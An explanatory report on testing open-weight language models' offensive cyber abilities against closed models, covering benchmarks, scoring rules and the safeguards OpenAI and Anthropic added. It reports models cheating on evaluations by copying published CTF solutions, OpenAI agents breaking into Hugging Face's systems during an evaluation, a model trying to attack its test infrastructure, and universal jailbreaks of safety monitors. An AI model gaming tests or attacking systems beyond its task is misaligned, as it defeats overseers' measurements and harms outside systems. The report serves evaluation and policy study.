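# Offensive cyber capability results for open-weight language models

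## Open-weight models and how their hacking ability is tested

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or through hosts the developer has approved. Both kinds of model can now do parts of a computer attacker's job, including finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them, and operating other machines through a command line. Government institutes, universities, private firms and the developers themselves test how much of that job a given model can do without human help.

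How open models compare with closed ones matters because some closed developers add safeguards once a model reaches a set level of cyber ability, and many of those safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights are public. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, reserves "open-source" for models whose code and training data are public too. Companies and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably.

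### Why nobody can undo a release

The developer of a closed model sees the traffic and can run classifiers (small models that flag dangerous requests), ban an account, fix a weakness the day after someone finds it, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses all of these options once it publishes the weights, because other people then hold copies on private machines and can pass them on. Releasing a corrected version does not replace those copies. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it away, often cheaply.

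The same properties also make open models useful. A hospital or a bank can run one without sending data to an outside company, and the provider cannot change or retire it. Some safety research also needs direct access to the parameters.

Much of the recent cyber testing concerns four open-weight models, all from Chinese companies.

| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 (preview, with weights) |
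| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026; weights on 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026; weights held back for two weeks |

DeepSeek (2026) published V4 Pro's weights when it announced the model. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, eleven days after the model's first release, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). Z.ai has since released them, and Hugging Face has counted about 410,000 downloads in one month. Some people may have downloaded the weights more than once, but the count suggests that a recall would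 achieve little.

Anyone can download these models, but few people can run them at home. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and users need to own or rent data-centre hardware to run a model of that size at a useful speed.

### The stages of an attack, and which test covers which

An attack on an organisation's computers goes roughly as follows. The attacker finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an outsider could use. They build an exploit, a working program or input that uses the flaw to make the system do something it should not allow. With the exploit or a stolen password, they gain access to a machine. They then move through the network, collecting credentials and taking over more machines until they reach their target.

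Each kind of test covers part of this sequence. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, tests how well models find vulnerabilities. So does FrontierCyber, a suite from the private evaluator Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes the suite as open-ended research on real targets.

The most widely reported test of exploit building is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself, and it has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

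Gaining access is the least tested stage of an attack. CVE-Bench comes closest to testing it, by requiring a model to use a publicly known vulnerability to cause some visible effect on a server. The large simulated networks start with the attacker already inside.

Those simulated networks are called cyber ranges, and they test movement from machine to machine. The most important one for open models is The Last Ones (TLO), which UK AISI built to resemble a corporate network. It has about 20 machines across four subnets, and the attack takes 32 dependent steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has a similar purpose. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes runs in which the model had to keep track of credentials and several systems through repeated setbacks. Range results should be read with caution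 because ranges are easier than real networks. TLO has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a path to the goal.

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) draw on skills from different stages of an attack. Each is a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, or takes apart a file, to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. A puzzle may need some cryptography or a small exploit, but none needs the sustained effort of a full attack. UK AISI's "narrow" cyber tasks are about the same size. It used 70 of them to compare open and closed models. A technically minded non-specialist could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require ten or more years of experience in the field.

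### What happens in one test run

For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is UK AISI's counterpart and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published on science and mathematics tests.

On its own, a language model only produces text, so the evaluator runs it in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. CAISI used a simple harness called ReAct. The model writes its reasoning and a command, the harness runs the command in an isolated test environment and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. This repeats until the model submits an answer or its budget runs out. An automatic grader then checks for the flag or the effect on the target.

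A better harness can raise a model's score. UK AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's harness and gained nearly ten percentage points on its development tasks. The improved harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (fragments of text, often short words or parts of words) that a non-optimised harness had needed. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means prompting, tooling or training a model so that the test shows its full ability. UK AISI did no special elicitation for the open models it compared with closed ones, and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

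Users can also keep training open models after release. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to the training it did on top of that base (*GLM-5.3*, model card, 2026). A score for the released weights is therefore a poor guide to the most that a skilled and well-funded user could get out of them.

Evaluators also have to decide how to handle safeguards. For their ability tests, CAISI and UK AISI used versions of the closed US models that ordinary customers do not get. These versions lack system-level safeguards, which are the monitoring and classifiers that a developer runs around a model. CAISI left trained-in refusals in place for every model, including GLM-5.2, although a determined user of GLM-5.2 could remove them.

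The token budget caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the narrow tasks in its open-versus-closed comparison and 100 million on TLO. CAISI weights tokens by type, counting output in full, new input at 23%, and total input at 2%. The harness feeds the growing record back to the model every turn, so total input soon far exceeds the other two counts. An attempt with 500,000 tokens of output, 1 million of new input and 13.5 million of total input uses 500,000 + 230,000 + 270,000 = 1 million weighted tokens, which is the limit on CAISI's CTF benchmark. On ExploitBench, CAISI instead caps the number of messages at 300.

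Developers sometimes set a time limit. For ExploitGym, another exploit-building benchmark, Z.ai gave models two hours or six, and calculated the time spent from each model's typical speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore produce nearly three times as much text as Kimi K3 in the same two hours. This comparison may well be fair for users who care about waiting time, but it differs from one with equal token budgets.

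### From attempts to a score

Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators usually run a task several times. How they combine those attempts into a score can change the result a lot.

Suppose a model gets five attempts at each of four tasks. It solves task A five times, task B twice, task C once and task D never. That makes 8 successes in 20 attempts, an average success rate of 40%. But if a task counts as solved when at least one of the five attempts succeeds, the same runs score 75%, because the model solved three of the four tasks. A second model that always solves A and B but never C or D scores 50% under both rules, so it ranks above the first model on average success rate and below it when one success is enough.

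The difference between the chance of at least one success and the average success rate grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 10% and *k* = 10, this is about 65%, while the average stays at 10%.

The better rule for judging danger depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry unnoticed needs to succeed only once, and retries on open models can be very cheap. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on TLO costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed models from the US company Anthropic), $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs. The average success rate is more informative when the network's defenders notice failed attempts.

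The government institutes mostly report averages. Z.ai reports a single run per task on CyberGym and ExploitGym, which estimates the same average with more noise. But on ExploitBench it pools results across three revisions and credits a model with every capability it reached in any of them, which Z.ai describes as the benchmark's official rule. Comparing two ExploitBench figures for the same model therefore requires knowing how each evaluator pooled its runs.

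Tests with many steps also give credit for partial progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in TLO, a 32-step test, and completed every step in one of ten attempts. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is less than halfway in difficulty. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of full completion runs from under 1% to about 45%.

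CAISI combines several benchmarks into one number using item response theory, a method used to score human exams. Every model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and every task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. CAISI fits these values to all the results it has and rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. Each estimate reflects only the skills its benchmarks test, and Kimi K3's is based on ExploitBench alone.

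A model can also pass a test without showing the skill being tested. In a November 2025 post on cheating in its own evaluations, CAISI described models that looked up published solutions to CTF puzzles online, and others that passed the CVE-Bench grader without exploiting the intended vulnerability. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks. Z.ai restricts internet access during its cyber tests to prevent cheating.

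### Who runs the tests, and what they stand to gain

UK AISI sells nothing, but its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, so it has some institutional reason to look for them. It relies on closed developers for access to their models, sometimes before release, but it can test open models without anyone's permission.

CAISI's position is more awkward. It is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it says its tasks include assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and, through the institute, advancing American leadership in AI. It is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its sponsors would like to hear that a Chinese model trails the American ones. That is a good reason to want a second measurement when CAISI reports such a result, though it is not evidence of bias.

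Developers have the most obvious stake, since high scores attract customers and, for a listed company like Z.ai, investors. They choose which tests to publish and under what conditions. Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2 and three sets for GLM-5.3. For a developer of closed models with published thresholds, a high cyber score can also be a disadvantage, because it can oblige the company to add safeguards.

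University groups mostly build the benchmarks that others run. They benefit when a benchmark becomes a standard, so they have a reason to release it publicly, which makes it easier for models to find the answers. Irregular and similar firms sell testing, and demand for it rises with concern about what models can do. Irregular's write-up of GLM-5.2 gives the number of tasks solved but not the number in each suite, so outsiders cannot calculate success rates.

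For GLM-5.2, at least, evaluators with different interests reached similar results. CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular each ran their own tests and placed the model near Claude Opus 4.6, either overall or on short technical tasks. However, Irregular found it less reliable, and both Irregular and UK AISI found it weaker on long attacks.

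## The cyber levels at which closed developers added safeguards

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted what some users could do with their strongest models because those models had become good at hacking. OpenAI acted under a written policy that defines cyber levels, while Anthropic, whose policy has no cyber level, decided model by model. An open model can therefore match a closed model that got extra safeguards without reaching any agreed threshold, so it matters which closed model it matched and why the developer added the safeguards.

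OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, was first published in December 2023 and has two cyber levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a model at the High level as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

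OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical level. The first is to build working zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

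Google also has written thresholds, which its Frontier Safety Framework calls "critical capability levels". Each level has an alert threshold below it to give the company time to prepare. The cyber level concerns significant help to people mounting high-impact attacks. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for that level but had not reached the level itself, and Google said it was speeding up its work on mitigations. Because the alert led to preparation rather than a restriction on users, it is a less useful comparison than the steps OpenAI and Anthropic took.

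### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put it more strongly in a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the first model that "hits 'high'".

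OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay unnoticed. It uses one benchmark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three.

- On professional-level CTFs, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
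- On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, it scored 90% against the predecessor's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 web-application challenges three times each, and gave the model neither a description of the vulnerability nor the source code.
- On OpenAI's private Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated network attacks, it passed 12 scenarios (80%) against the predecessor's 8. A scenario counts as passed if one of 16 attempts succeeds.

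The two models' CVE-Bench scores differ by only three percentage points, or about three of the 102 runs (34 challenges, each run three times). OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on consistency. If that judgment had rested on CVE-Bench alone, the difference between the two models could easily have been noise. The jump on the Cyber Range is more convincing, although the model still failed the scenario in which it had to evade security monitoring.

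Irregular's results in the same card are less alarming. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of Irregular's network-attack challenges on average, 72% of its vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, and 53% of its evasion challenges. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53%, though in a different harness. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. OpenAI says that excelling on its own three benchmarks is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, partly because its simulated networks have no defenders to interrupt an attack. These results do not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could run real operations against defended targets.

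OpenAI kept the model available to the public but added several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful actions such as stealing credentials. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which judges how dangerous they are. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that high-risk traffic then goes to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI also records strikes against accounts and requires people who often do high-risk security work to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

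These layers miss some harmful responses and flag harmless ones. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second model caught 88.8% of the responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI recruited outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. They spent 1,375 hours attacking this monitor and found six complete ones. UK AISI took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when each request got up to 200 tries. A user who gets through still risks detection and a ban, so the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex made misuse harder but not impossible.

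Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. The model's system card says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets no formal cyber threshold at any safety level. The card nevertheless reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests. It solved about 100% of the challenges it was given from Cybench, a public set of 40 CTFs, within 30 attempts each. It scored 66% on CyberGym with one attempt per task. Anthropic concluded that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress.

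Anthropic added cyber safeguards although no threshold required them. According to Cyber Security News, the company developed six probes, which detect signs of misuse in a model's internal activity as it writes. It also changed its enforcement procedures, which could eventually include blocking suspicious traffic in real time. Anthropic warned that this would "create friction for legitimate research" (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

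A LessWrong post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, objects that this leaves cyber governance to Anthropic's discretion just when its measurements have stopped being informative. The objection is fair about predictability, because no outsider could have predicted which score would bring which safeguard. But discretion also let Anthropic act in February on Opus 4.6, which was still poor at the most dangerous part of the work, building exploits on its own. Anthropic's researchers later put its success rate at that task close to zero.

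### April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

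No written threshold required this decision either. Anthropic states in a footnote to its system card for Mythos Preview that the choice "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In a later company post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to build exploits was a primary reason for the restricted rollout. They were most worried that it could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those blocks into a complete attack chain.

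Anthropic relied almost entirely on access control, limiting the model to vetted Glasswing partners. It ran probes on their traffic to sort it into prohibited use, high-risk dual use (such as exploit development) and ordinary dual use (such as looking for vulnerabilities). It blocked nothing based on those probes, because the partners were defenders who needed the same functions that a classifier would stop. Glasswing partners therefore met fewer obstacles than GPT-5.3-Codex customers did.

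Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders. How long that head start lasts depends on how quickly other developers, including those who publish their weights, catch up.

The benchmark scores behind the decision were high. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each, and scored 83% on CyberGym. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) relied more on real software in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In one test, they ran models from about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control over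 what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and it had produced a working exploit by morning.

### Did Anthropic overstate what Mythos Preview can do?

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* notes that the model stirred debate among security specialists. The obvious reason for doubt is that Anthropic was describing its own product and outsiders could check few of its claims. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so the team withheld the details of the rest and conceded that this made some of its claims hard to verify. The team did publish cryptographic fingerprints of the unreleased reports. These let anyone confirm later that Anthropic already had a given report in April, but they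 don't show that the flaw is serious.

The figure of "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities is also an extrapolation. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This high agreement supports the estimate if those reports are representative of the rest.

Some of the flaws Anthropic showcased were also less dangerous than they sound. The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The team thought the 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, would be hard to turn into an exploit. The model failed to build a working exploit for a third flaw, in software that isolates virtual machines. The same post also describes complete exploits, including one that gave an unauthenticated outsider full control of a FreeBSD server.

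Anthropic gave its models crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked them to build exploits. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%, while Opus 4.6 had managed it twice in several hundred. However, Anthropic's card reports that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, and that the test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a third-party summary of the card's charts, although the model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts. Opus 4.6 achieved almost no full code execution in the repeated test.

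Picking out the two most useful bugs from 50 categories of crashes is a real part of an attacker's job, and Opus 4.6 could not do it reliably. The 72.4% figure is the success rate when two convenient bugs are available, and it would be badly misleading as a general rate of turning Firefox crashes into exploits.

Some evidence came from outside Anthropic. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs after scanning the browser with Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities in a later version. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that a single such bug in a hardened target would have been a "red-alert" in 2025. Mozilla had worked with Anthropic on the earlier bugs, so it is not fully independent, and the two scans may have differed in effort as well as in model. However, Mozilla knows its own code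 and has little reason to exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in it.

External testers, whom the system card does not name, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private cyber ranges. It finished a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It could not complete a range modelled on industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

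There is strong evidence that the model is good at finding vulnerabilities, and Mozilla's experience supports this. The model was far better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits, but its results were more uneven than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic did not claim that the model could succeed against an actively defended network, and published no evidence that it could.

Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. On 6 October 2026, it announced three access tiers for qualifying security professionals, who face less blocking than ordinary users, and it is moving the Glasswing members into one of them. The tiers include Mythos 5.1. The system card for that model describes it and Claude Fable 5.1 as the strongest in cyber of any models Anthropic had released. An open model that matches Mythos Preview today has therefore reached the frontier as it stood in April.

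### September 2026: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied its High cyber level throughout the spring and summer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking calls it the first general-purpose model to get the High cyber protections, which until then had applied only to the specialised Codex line. GPT-5.5 was also at High. In August OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including the later GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and not Critical. Although the level stayed the same for GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's probes do.

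On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher level, Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. It had used the same precautionary reasoning in February. On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed the model met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026), a positive finding it had not made for High.

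Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used much less text. During these tests, it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one chain of exploits that took over the host computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. This evidence is closer to the written threshold than any benchmark score, because the flaws were new and the targets were real. It still doesn't quite match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems, because the post describes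 success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may well have seen more than it published, but outsiders can't verify that.

OpenAI's safeguards at the High level had dealt mainly with misuse by customers. At the Critical level, it also set out to guard against the model acting without authorisation, during development as well as after release. It had reason to worry about this because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It then tested whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when given the hardest tasks from that evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did.

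For release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. It refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors read the model's reasoning and can halt an action that looks unauthorised. OpenAI applies a stricter policy to accounts it considers risky and monitors them across conversations. The company expected false alarms, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these could stop work unrelated to security.

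According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model broadly on 3 September but opened its advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The benchmark results in *Path to Astra* come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so most customers cannot get that performance.

### Using these steps as a yardstick

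The developers' decisions can be roughly ordered by model capability, but they don't form a single scale of risk or strictness. OpenAI took both of its steps under a formal threshold, the first as a precaution and the second because it found that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic based its two steps on judgements about particular models. Access also didn't tighten steadily as capability rose, since any paying customer can use some version of Astra, while Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations.

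The companies' test results overlap very little, which makes it hard to compare an open model against these levels. The system cards for the two February models share no cyber benchmark. OpenAI's Cyber Range is private, so outsiders can't run an open model on it under the same conditions, but they can run CyberGym and ExploitBench. An open model that equals GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench has matched only part of the evidence that led OpenAI to act. OpenAI required strong results on all three of its tests and still called the rating a precaution.

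The table groups the decisions into three levels. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 share the lowest because they came out on the same day and both developers kept their model on general release and added monitoring.

| Rung | Date and basis | Main safeguards | Reference scores from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026. OpenAI: High, as a precaution. Anthropic: judgement, no cyber threshold | General release with misuse monitoring. OpenAI also rerouted risky traffic and required identity checks for frequent high-risk use | GPT-5.3-Codex: CVE-Bench 90%; OpenAI's Cyber Range 80% (one success in 16 attempts is enough). Opus 4.6: Cybench about 100% (one success in 30 is enough); CyberGym 66% |
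| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026. Judgement about one model, no cyber threshold | No general release; access for Project Glasswing partners, with monitoring but no blocking | Cybench 100% (average); CyberGym 83%; full code execution in Firefox test 72.4%, or 4.4% without the two most useful bugs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026. OpenAI: meets Critical | Stricter controls during development; broad release with stronger refusals and monitors that can halt actions; advanced cyber functions for selected testers | ExploitBench 100%; new exploit chains against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led tests |

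## Results on capture-the-flag tasks

By mid-2026, the best open-weight models solved about as many capture-the-flag tasks as closed models released in February 2026, and far fewer than closed models released in April. This comparison relies on a handful of test suites, some of them small, and on graders that check only whether a model submitted the right flag.

### Inside a CTF suite

CTF task designers plant a weakness in a program or file, hide the flag behind it, and write a short description for the solver. In a cryptography task, the solver may get a scrambled message and the flawed code that scrambled it. In a reverse-engineering task, the solver gets a compiled program and must work out what it does without the source code. A web task usually has a live server, with the flag somewhere that ordinary visitors can't reach.

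Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a public set of 40 CTFs taken from past competitions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) lists Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks, which come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Thirteen of them are cryptography puzzles. Solutions to many such puzzles are now online because contestants and organisers often publish them after the event.

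NYU CTF Bench also reuses old competition challenges. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from a project called CTFusion, in which agents scored 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench but 6.3% on challenges from live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder. However, in CTFusion's tests, web search also raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags the agent submitted came from published solutions.

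CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult challenges on a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University. It is much larger than Cybench, which makes its scores more precise, but it is public, and CAISI did not list it among the benchmarks in its suite that models could not have seen in training.

UK AISI's narrow tasks cover vulnerability research, exploitation, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. The full suite has 96 tasks, but AISI compared open and closed models on 70 of them so that it could include results from older models. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The last column of the table shows how much a tier's score changes when a model goes from never solving one task to always solving it.

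| Tier | Typical solver | Tasks | Effect of one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 | 5.6 points |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 | 4 points |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 | 12.5 points |

### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

In 2025, CAISI used Cybench to compare open and closed models. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, each solved 40% of the tasks. DeepSeek's earlier R1 had solved 16.7%, and an updated version of R1 had solved 35.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss had the highest score of the open-weight models in the comparison, at 49.5%. This was slightly higher than the 46.9% scored by Anthropic's closed model Opus 4, but well below the 73.5% scored by OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.

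The strongest closed models soon scored too high on Cybench for it to distinguish between them. By July 2026, CAISI was listing Cybench as a historical benchmark and reporting CTF results from CTF-Archive-Diamond instead. Scores on the two suites aren't comparable, so a drop from 40% on Cybench to 32% on the newer suite doesn't mean open models got worse.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% in CAISI's table, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. According to a footnote, CAISI ran V4 Pro on part of the suite and used item response theory to estimate how it would have done on the rest.

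The method uses the fitted ability and difficulty values to predict the chance of success on each challenge the model did not attempt. If three of those challenges had predicted chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, they would add 1.2 solved challenges to the total. The method assumes that success on every challenge depends on the same single ability. If V4 Pro is unusually good at cryptography and the subset contained a lot of cryptography, the estimate will be too high. CAISI gives neither the size of the subset nor a margin of error, so the score is best read as "about a third". The 39-point gap to GPT-5.5 is probably too wide for imputation error to explain, but the tie with GPT-5.4 mini may not be real.

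V4 Pro looked roughly level with Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but it trailed by 14 points on this one. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so V4 Pro's poor score did not influence the choice of this benchmark.

GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's July assessment reported scores with standard errors, and the size of those errors is consistent with one attempt at each of the 285 challenges. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of challenges and also includes the Opus 4.6 score from the V4 Pro evaluation.

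| Model | Weights | CTF-Archive-Diamond score | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 201 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 187 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 48.4% ± 3.0 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 46% | about 131 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39.3% ± 2.9 | 112 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32% (imputed) | about 91 |

CAISI placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 overall, but GLM-5.2 scored about 7 points lower on this suite. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so that gap could be due to chance. But the data fit a true lead of almost 15 points for Opus 4.6 as well, so they don't show that the two models are equal. GLM-5.2 scored 31 points below GPT-5.5, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance.

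### UK AISI's matches and what they cost

UK AISI's results are slightly more favourable to the open models. On the 70 narrow tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5. The open models matched the same counterparts when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task and used the full suite. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got a result after a few repeat attempts.

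On short tasks, GLM-5.2 therefore matched the two closed models that led their developers to add cyber safeguards in February. This is limited evidence that GLM-5.2 is as dangerous as those models, because CTFs were only one of the three kinds of test behind OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex.

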